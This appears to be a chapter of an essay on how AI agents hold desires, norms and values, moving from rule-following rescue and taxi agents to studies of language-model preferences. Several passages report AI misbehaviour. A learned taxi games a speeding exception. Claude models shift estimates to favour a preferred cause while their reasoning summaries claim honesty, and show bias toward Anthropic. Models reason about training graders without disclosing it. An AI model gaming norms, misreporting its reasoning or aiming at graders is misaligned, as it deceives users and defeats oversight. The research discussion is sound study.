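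In the paper's illustration, the user assigns the vehicle to fetch John, and it could pick up Sheila on the way. Both the utilitarian and the combined agent detour to fetch her, and John's time runs out. The dutiful agent predicts this, so it leaves Sheila and fetches John. Having fulfilled that commitment, it is free to pick up a third victim, Max.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran each agent on the same 1,000 random maps. Each map was a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims and five hazard zones, each four cells by four. The vehicle could carry two victims at once, had 45 units of time to reach each victim, and considered detours only to victims within five cells. An ordinary move took one unit of time. In one condition, moving into a hazard cell took six units. In the other it took one, although it still broke the norm. The agents rescued the assigned victim in the following shares of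 the maps:

| Agent | Hazards cost extra time | Hazards cost no extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Combined | Relatively low | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The deontic agent beat the amoral one in the first condition only because moving through hazard zones took extra time. Without that delay, the amoral agent never failed, since no two cells on such a grid are more than 38 moves apart. The three agents that followed the norm never entered a hazard zone in either condition, and when hazards caused no delay, they missed some rescues because of their detours.

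In the second condition, adding commitment preservation to the combined agent raised the share of assigned victims rescued from 50.7% to 81.1%. The average number of people rescued per map also rose, from 1.361 to 1.540, so the gain didn't come from neglecting the other victims. In the first condition too, the dutiful agent rescued more people on average than any other agent.

It is surprising that an agent with an extra restriction should rescue more people than one that is freer to pursue rescues. The explanation is probably that the utilitarian and combined agents are short-sighted. Their score gives 100 points for each victim rescued and 50 for each one on board, and subtracts 100 for each death, as well as points for time and exposure to hazards. When they consider a detour, they compare their present score with the score they would have just after picking up the extra victim. Someone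 four moves away adds 50 and costs 4, so they go. If the assigned victim dies ten moves later as a result, the loss of 100 never enters the calculation. The dutiful agent does look ahead, at least for the assigned victim. (It also makes at most one detour per mission, which may help.)

The experiment shows that a simple check on whether an agent can still keep a commitment can make up for a lot of missing foresight, which is close to Bratman's explanation of why people with limited time to think need plans. It doesn't show that commitments do better than maximising, because a utilitarian agent that looked ahead to the end of the mission might rescue at least as many people as the dutiful one. If that utilitarian agent also counted John as 300 and everyone else as 100, it would prefer rescuing John and Max to rescuing Sheila and Max, by 400 to 200.

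The dutiful design also depends on the task being worth a commitment. Here the task is to save a life. Under the same rule, the delivery robot would help the injured person only if it could still deliver the parcel by noon.

### A taxi that learns norms, and how to get round them

The rescue agents follow one simple norm that has no exceptions. In the University of Luxembourg doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) trains agents to follow norms that have exceptions, which may have exceptions of their own. Pinocchio stands for a learning agent that will do anything for a reward, and Jiminy Cricket stands for an adviser that tells the agent when it has broken a norm.

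The adviser contains a model of each party with an interest in the agent's behaviour. In the main example, the agent is a self-driving taxi, and the parties are the taxi company and the police. One norm forbids stopping on the road. The company's model contains the argument that taxis are exempt because they have to let passengers in. The police model contains the counterargument that the exemption doesn't hold if there is a parking spot nearby. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if other arguments that stand defeat all its attackers. So if there is a parking spot nearby, the police argument defeats the company's, and the norm applies. Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts such arguments from data, so designers don't have to write all of them by hand.

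During training, the taxi gets its usual reward and a separate signal of −1 for each violation. For each action it learns two estimates, one of its future reward and one of its future violations. It then considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations, and picks the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose a customer is waiting near a parking spot in a street with a limit of 50 kilometres per hour. The taxi's estimates are:

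| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on to the parking spot at 50. Its utility is lexicographic, meaning that avoiding violations takes priority over reward. A more relaxed version tolerates a set number of violations, and in one test a taxi using it took a shortcut across the pavement.

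After two million training steps in a small simulated town, the taxi broke no norms and earned a reward of 77 out of a possible 79. Designers can then remove the models of the company and the police, which keeps those parties' information private. Without these models, the taxi no longer considers any arguments on the road. It acts only on the two estimates that the arguments led it to form during training.

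The taxi also found a way around the speed limit. The company's model allows speeding if the taxi is running late, and it counts the taxi as late whenever it has a passenger in the evening. In a version of the simulation where waiting without a passenger was not penalised, the taxi learned to wait until evening before picking anyone up, and then drove fast without breaking any norm. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so they could go outside.

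To prevent this, Alcaraz has the agent track whether it is responsible for an exception, meaning that it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some alternative would have. The agent then tries to avoid exploiting exceptions it has created. But creating an exception can be legitimate. For example, a tram that is allowed to speed when it is late may wait at a busy stop because many people want to get on. The most refined version of the method lets the tram wait, but has it make up the time by shortening its next stop instead of speeding.

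Alcaraz tested three versions of the method on six small cases. The versions behaved correctly in four, five and six cases respectively, while an agent that only maximised reward did so in one. The perfect score is weak evidence about real traffic, because Alcaraz designed the cases around the same definition of norm avoidance that the method uses. The method also doesn't cover agents that work together. Two taxis could each create the exception that the other needs, and neither would be responsible for the exception it used.

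### Penalties, filters and reasons

There are three main ways to make the delivery robot stop for injured people. The simplest is to add a penalty to its objective, but enough deliveries will outweigh any finite penalty, just as enough tasks outweighed obedience for the shutdown robot. A very large penalty can also stop the robot from working at all. If each delivery is worth 10, the penalty is 5,000 and the robot has a 1% chance on each trip of failing to notice someone, the expected penalty is 50 per trip, so the robot does best by never leaving the depot. Alcaraz considers multiplying the reward by zero after a violation instead, but this benefits an agent whose reward is negative, and a second violation then has no further effect.

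Another way is to filter the robot's actions. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which Muñoz-Avila and colleagues cite as early work in this area, vetoes any action that would violate a fixed set of constraints. This has the advantage that the robot cannot take a forbidden action, however large the reward. But filters typically fail because they check one action at a time. Suppose the robot must not drive past injured people or stop in tunnels. The filter lets it enter a tunnel, since that breaks neither rule, but if someone is lying hurt inside, every action the robot has left is forbidden. As Alcaraz points out about a similar design, an agent that has learned only about rewards then cannot tell which violation is worse.

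A filter removes options but leaves the agent free to choose among the rest for any reason. So it also can't rule out a reason, as Colin's promise did when it excluded his book from the choice of school.

The robot could instead treat the injury as a reason to stop, and weigh it against whatever else is relevant. It could then drive on if a paramedic is already there, or if the parcel contains insulin that someone needs more urgently. The arguments between the taxi company and the police partly work this way, as do obligations in the BOID architecture. Alcaraz also describes earlier designs in which agents recognise a norm and then decide whether to obey it. An agent like this can handle cases its designers never thought of, but it can also get them wrong, and its behaviour is hard to check in advance. An agent that understands exceptions can also look for them or bring them about. The taxi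 did this without any bad intentions, because it had learned which behaviour was rewarded.

Some ways of evading a norm work under all three methods. If stopping delays it, a robot that plans ahead might learn to take back streets where it never meets anybody. It would then incur no penalty, trigger no veto and have no reason to stop. To prevent this, its designers would have to give it some concern for injured people as well as a norm about what to do when it meets one.

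### Whether a machine could choose its own ends

All of these agents get their desires and norms from their designers, and even the rescue agents rebel only in ways that somebody programmed. To go further, *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) extends the BOID architecture as part of a project to make explicit how an agent reasons about which future goals to adopt. But an agent that adopts new goals because of the desires and obligations it already has may still not be choosing its ends in the sense that interests philosophers.

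Engineers call a robot autonomous if it can work without human guidance, even if its goal is fixed. Philosophers usually mean something stronger, that an agent decides its own goals or principles. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argued in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that a machine could be autonomous in this stronger sense. Many writers on AI think that a machine would never change its final goal, because it would judge any change by the goal it already has. Totschnig objects that an agent with general intelligence has to develop its own understanding of the world and of itself, and that it understands its goals in those terms. When its understanding changes, he argues, its goals can change too.

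Suppose the delivery robot's goal is to serve its customers, and it learns that one of them is ordering more and more alcohol and wants to stop. It has to decide whether bringing the next bottle would serve him. Its original goal doesn't settle this, just as Beth's plan to write a novel didn't settle how good the novel had to be.

One reply is that interpreting a goal is different from choosing one. If the robot decides that serving the customer means looking after his health, either it had a standard for preferring that interpretation, which was part of what it already wanted, or its choice was arbitrary, and neither is autonomy. Being able to reconsider a goal also doesn't give an agent a motive to do so. The sand counter might understand that counting sand is pointless by human standards and still carry on counting.

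This reply is a strong objection to the claim that intelligence alone would lead a machine to give up its goals. It is a weaker argument that machines can't set their own ends, because people also revise their ends by standards they already have, many of which they got from their parents, and we still call some people autonomous. Whether a machine can set its own ends probably depends largely on its design. An agent that calculates everything from one fixed function has nothing else to judge that function by, but one with several desires, norms and half-settled ends can use some of them to criticise others. Its ends may then change over time in ways its designers didn't foresee, which could make it harder to control.

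A related dispute is whether reason can only find the best means to given ends, as the instrumental view holds, or can also show that some ends aren't worth having, as the substantive view holds. The philosophers Ava Thomas Wright and Jacob Sparks apply this dispute to AI systems that learn their objectives from the people they help, like the robot in the assistance game. They welcome such systems but object that the research relies on an instrumental, economic model of human beings. They discuss two substantive alternatives, realism and constructivism. Realists hold that people are trying to respond to what is really worth doing and can be wrong about it. Constructivists, many of whom follow Kant, hold that valid ends are those that meet requirements built into rational agency itself, such as being able to justify one's principles to others.

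The choice of model could affect what a robot assistant does. Suppose a customer asks the robot to deliver a package to his ex-wife every day, though she has asked him to stop. On the economic model, his request is evidence of what he prefers, and her objection matters only if the robot also has to satisfy her preferences. A realist could design the robot to treat the request as his opinion about what is worth doing, and the robot might question that opinion. A robot with a constructivist design might refuse because he couldn't justify the deliveries to her.

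A robot with opinions about which ends are worthwhile might be paternalistic or enforce its designers' opinions. The economic model does not completely avoid these risks, although it is popular partly because it seems to. Designers who use it still have to decide whose preferences count, and whether to count the desire of the customer who orders alcohol tonight or his stated wish to stop drinking.

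## What language models are trained to value, and what their choices show

The designers of the delivery robot and the taxi chose each agent's motives and where its program would store them. Nobody writes motives this way into a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict text, and further training makes it more helpful and less likely to do harm. Both stages only adjust billions of numbers, none of which has a label such as "desire" or "obligation". Researchers trying to find out what a model values have therefore mostly studied its choices, as economists do with people.

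### Turning answers into utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each language model two events at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and put the options in both orders. They say they tested 23 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though their appendix lists 33.

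A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they let utilities vary too. The utility of an outcome o follows a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o), and the model picks whichever outcome happens to have the higher utility at the time. The probability that it picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the fall in poverty has a mean of 1, the kayak has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the fall in poverty about 84% of the time.

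The larger the model, the better such utilities matched its choices. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios of outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. Mazeika and colleagues measured accuracy on comparisons they had left out of the fitting, so the utilities predicted new choices, though only in answer to the same kind of question. Some of those predictions must have been easy, since a function that only separated gifts from disasters would get many pairs right.

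Some of the utilities were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve a × ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives in each country, much as Bernoulli had done for money, and then looked for the numbers of lives in two countries that had equal utility. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly.

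Mazeika and colleagues found that simple formulas applied to a model's internal activity could recover its utilities, and did so more accurately in larger models. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose. To show that, researchers would have to alter the activity and see whether the choices changed to match. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility in just over 60% of cases. That is impressive if there were many options, but just under 40% of the answers still did not match the utilities.

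Forcing a model to choose also hides any gaps in its preferences. Models sometimes answered "A" whichever option came first, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as indifference. They average the answers over both orders, which gives each option 50% in these cases, and found that this made the utilities more accurate. But a model that couldn't rank a legal career against a musical one might answer the same way. Slightly improving one option, which showed that the graduate wasn't indifferent, could also distinguish an indifferent model from one that can't rank the options.

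### When the task changes

A ranking of preferences would predict little if it depended on the exact wording of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and inserted unrelated software logs before the questions. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version hardly changed.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's preferences change with its task. Five models chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The 50 outcomes included nuclear war, sums of money and deaths averted in seven regions of the world. The broad order stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but on average 61% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between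 at least two tasks. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other two writing tasks or with no task.

Exchange rates changed even more. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and the price of a life in money nearly doubled. Exchange rates depend on which outcome is assigned zero utility, and Trhlik and colleagues chose "no change". If an outcome's utility is close to zero, a tiny shift can multiply its exchange rate many times, so the most extreme cases, where rates changed more than 38-fold, mean little. The typical change is harder to dismiss. In a related experiment on ranking countries, changing the task made a significant difference to one model's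 choices in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10%.

One could fit a single function to all of this by treating "a life saved, while writing a Reddit post" as a separate outcome. But as with the 8.02 apple, that function would predict nothing about a task nobody had tried. So utilities from one setting predict a model's coarse choices in another, but not its finer ones. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it thinks a typical poster would.

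This instability also matters when models spend other people's money. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' economic choices depend on how the options are presented, and warns that a trader could use a model's circular choices as a money pump against the person it works for. A model's estimates of that person's preferences may be no more coherent. If a model estimates that a customer would pay $30 for a lamp and $50 for a chair, it should also estimate that she would pay $20 to swap the lamp for the chair. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested relations of this kind and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise such estimates.

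### From choosing to doing

People often don't do what they say they prefer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes how research on language models has moved from asking survey questions to observing what models choose in detailed scenarios. But a detailed scenario may still be hypothetical, and a model told that it controls a runaway trolley has no evidence that anyone is on the track.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers with their moves in games. It fits preferences to the answers alone and uses them to predict the results of the final round, where a player no longer has to plan ahead. The predictions differed from the actual results, most consistently in how much money the model itself received.

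In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models write better when doing so could bring about an outcome they prefer. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these predicted new choices of the same kind with 94% accuracy. They then told the models that they were competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. An agent that maximised expected utility would write better for an outcome it ranked highly, because a better entry is more likely to win. Other models judged the entries without seeing the prize, and preferred those written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

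The models could have written better. When the prompt urged them to do their best, judges preferred the result 77% of the time, and when it called a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" at the task, they preferred the result 61% of the time. Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore the prize altogether, since they wrote worse when it was something harmful. Training teaches models to avoid harmful requests, though, so they may have been reacting to the words and not the result. A model may also have preferences but do its best regardless, as a conscientious translator would. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the preferences are unreal, but it does show that utilities can predict one kind of choice very well and another kind of behaviour hardly at all.

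Preferences do influence some other behaviour. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate leisure activities, and separately asked them to pick one of two activities at random for a user. Several models tended to pick the one they had rated higher. Claude Opus 4.7 gave 73 out of 100 to climbing Mount Baldy and 20.5 to an expensive table at a nightclub. When it could use a clock to randomise the choice, it sometimes read the time before deciding which numbers would stand for which activity, and the climb was picked. Claude models that reasoned at maximum length showed no such bias.

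Another question was how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a bad cause if the estimate was above 40 million and to a good cause if it was lower. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million. A summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest, but a preference for good causes explains the revisions better than the reasons in the summary do.

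In a smaller exploratory test, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result. The results may differ because a transfer helps the recipient directly, whereas a good essay only improves the odds of winning a prize.

In a stricter test, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026, *AI Revealed Preferences*) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. When the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models were more likely to choose the shorter version for sorting words or converting temperatures than for inventing metaphors, with output length held equal across tasks. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. When choosing between questions, more capable models had fewer circular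 preferences. For workplace tasks, no clear trend with capability remained after the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured the option in a particular position.

These results support the second sense of representation for choices between tasks, because they show stable tendencies that an observer could use to predict which task a model will pick. They don't establish why the model picks it. Wang and colleagues deliberately use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, and take no position on whether a model minds being bored.

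### How comparisons become a reward

Developers don't only measure preferences. They also use human preferences to train models. Suppose that a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, an example that Edelman and colleagues use. The chatbot could supply the answers, explain the concepts without giving the answers, or refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare such replies two at a time, and a second model learns to give each reply a single number, its reward r. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, which for two replies means that

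P(people prefer x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

If 70% of raters prefer the explanation to the answers, the explanation's reward is about 0.85 higher. If 60% prefer the answers to a refusal, the difference is about 0.41. Together, these differences imply that about 78% would prefer the explanation to a refusal, even if nobody has compared the two. Further training adjusts the chatbot to produce replies with higher rewards. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model but still learns from comparisons.

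The reward can depend on the whole conversation, so the memory problems of Markov rewards matter less here. But the number doesn't record the raters' reasons. Some may have cared about the student's learning, others about the school's rules, and others just about the writing. The same 0.85 would result if 70% of the raters were certain the explanation was better and the rest were certain it was worse, or if every rater leaned slightly towards it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that researchers confuse judgements by one standard with overall preferences. A rater who thinks the answers would be more helpful to the student may still not want the chatbot to supply them.

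This way of thinking is widespread. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. Their sample probably leans towards this approach, because they selected papers by following citations of four influential works, most of them about training AI systems on human feedback.

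### Roles, thick values and written character

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training an AI system to meet the standards of its social role instead of satisfying its user's preferences. A tutor should help students understand an exam without answering it for them, while a service that prepares answer keys for teachers should supply the answers. The people affected, including teachers and other students in this example, would negotiate what each role requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to compare everything on a single scale.

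Roles supply some of the reasons that comparisons leave out, and they allow many AI systems to have different standards. They are less helpful for a general-purpose assistant, which may act as a tutor, a secretary and a confidant within an hour. For this case, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an ideal of a good assistant, but people who disagree about what the student should get may also disagree about what a good assistant would give him.

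*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues for representing values with more structure than a preference ordering or plain text. The plain-text instruction "be helpful", for example, could justify any of the three replies to the student. A "thick model of value" limits what can count as a value and records how values relate to one another and to people's lives. It might require a value to have a particular form, to come from a real practice, to be useful from many points of view, or to improve on an earlier value by correcting something the earlier one missed. It wouldn't dictate which values people should hold.

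Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed moral graph elicitation, one method already in use. A chatbot interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, for instance whether it is kind or supportive. Asking which outcome they prefer would divide them, and asking for their principles might produce slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice". The method treats values partly as dispositions to notice certain reasons, as Scheffler's account of valuing does.

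The method has an obvious weakness in that, for some participants, "pro-life" is the value itself rather than a slogan covering one up, and an interview that steers them towards kindness may hide a disagreement without resolving it. In reply to a similar worry, Edelman and colleagues say that any way of eliciting values involves some view of what values are, and that it is better to state that view openly. They also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

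They group written constitutions with the plain texts they criticise. The best-known constitution is the one Anthropic uses to train Claude. In the January 2026 version, which Betley and colleagues quote, Anthropic favours "good values and judgment" over strict rules, an aim close to training for virtues. Anthropic also explains its reasons at length, so the objection to "be helpful" applies less directly, though nobody can verify that a model will combine the document's many considerations in the intended way.

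The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, which restrict what Claude does without giving it goals to promote. For example, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but it need not do whatever would prevent the most attacks. It should keep to a constraint even if that means someone will later retrain it to break one. George's refusal to do a week of weapons research, even to avoid a year of it, has the same structure.

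OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on procedure, giving each instruction a level of authority that determines which one a model should follow when two conflict. Betley and colleagues suggest that this difference might affect how much a model's values bias its answers. Claude's constitution tells it not to favour Anthropic's interests when helping people. Yet when a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI. The effect in Claude was small, the researchers had developed most of their tests on Claude, and GPT models may care less about their developer. But the Claude result does show that the values a developer sets out in a constitution aren't a reliable guide to the values a model ends up with.

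### What someone like me does here

Joel Leibo and colleagues' theory of appropriateness gives outcomes a much smaller role in explaining behaviour. It holds that people decide what to do largely by asking, usually without noticing, what a person like them does in a situation like this. Someone who jokes with her friends and keeps quiet at a funeral needn't have compared the results of joking in each place. She has learned what people in her culture do there, through others' approval and disapproval, and she completes the pattern much as she might finish a familiar sentence. These standards change over time and differ between groups.

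The theory suits language models well, because they first learn to complete patterns in human writing. It would explain why Trhlik and colleagues' models chose differently in a Reddit post and a school essay. It also fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that a model wrote better essays when told it was a world-class essayist, but not when offered an outcome it preferred, since a world-class essayist would write well whatever the outcome offered.

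But the theory can become as empty as the claim that everyone maximises something. If a model acts differently in two situations, a defender can always say that the situations were of different kinds, or that the model took itself for a different kind of person. To make predictions, the theory needs a list of roles and situations fixed in advance. It could then be proved wrong, for instance if models in the same role and situation reliably chose differently when only the consequences changed. The giraffe question comes close to this, although a defender could reply that helping a good cause is what a well-meaning assistant does.

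Leibo and colleagues apply the theory to AI, noting that behaviour appropriate for a comedy-writing assistant isn't appropriate for a customer-service agent. On this view, developers shouldn't look for one set of values that suits every use, and should expect communities to keep disagreeing about what is acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal about roles is similar, but the two can conflict. If most students in a class share exam answers, handing them over may be what people there expect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could still object that the teacher and the honest students never agreed to that norm.

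### The training signal and the motive

To teach a model any of these targets, such as a tutor's standards or the contents of a constitution, developers need examples or judges. The training software turns each example or verdict into a score and adjusts the model to improve that score. A critic could conclude that the alternatives only change who decides the reward, and that the result is always a reward maximiser.

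That conclusion rests on confusing the training signal with the motive of the agent it produces. Suppose that an explanation of the exam's concepts earns a high score. The software then changes the model slightly to make similar replies more likely. The model needn't represent the score at all, and it goes on answering students after training ends, when nobody is scoring it. Its answers then depend on what those changes have built up. As with the cleaning robot, that could be, for example, concern for the student's learning, a habit of explaining things, or a tendency to guess what graders like.

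The three would respond differently if a teacher asked for an answer key. A model that cares about learning would provide one, while a model with only the habit would explain the concepts to her, though she already knows them. The third model's response would depend on what it thinks graders want.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that models' preferences can differ from what their training rewards. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, yet the models avoid it when they have a choice. Wang and colleagues couldn't compare these models with versions that had only learned to predict text, so they can't say where the aversion comes from. The models may have learned it from the many people who have written about being bored, so it could be a product of training even if developers didn't intend it.

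Even training a model directly on preferences may do little beyond changing its answers to forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would, and its agreement with the assembly on new forced-choice questions rose from 73% to 91%. But when asked open questions, it named the option with the highest utility 30% of the time, down from 37% before the training.

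Models do sometimes come to think about the reward signal. Betley and colleagues note that Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 describe models reasoning about the graders used in training, mostly without mentioning it in their written reasoning. We therefore have to study a given model to learn whether it aims at its reward, because we can't infer this from the training method or the reward function.

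The distinction also limits what richer targets can achieve. Rewarding a model for meeting a tutor's standards may not make it care about those standards, just as rewarding it for pleasing raters may not make it want to please them. A richer target can still help developers choose what to train and test on. If raters only compare replies to students, their ratings won't show how a model treats the teacher. A developer who starts from the role of a tutor has to ask who is entitled to the answers, and so has a reason to include the teacher's request.
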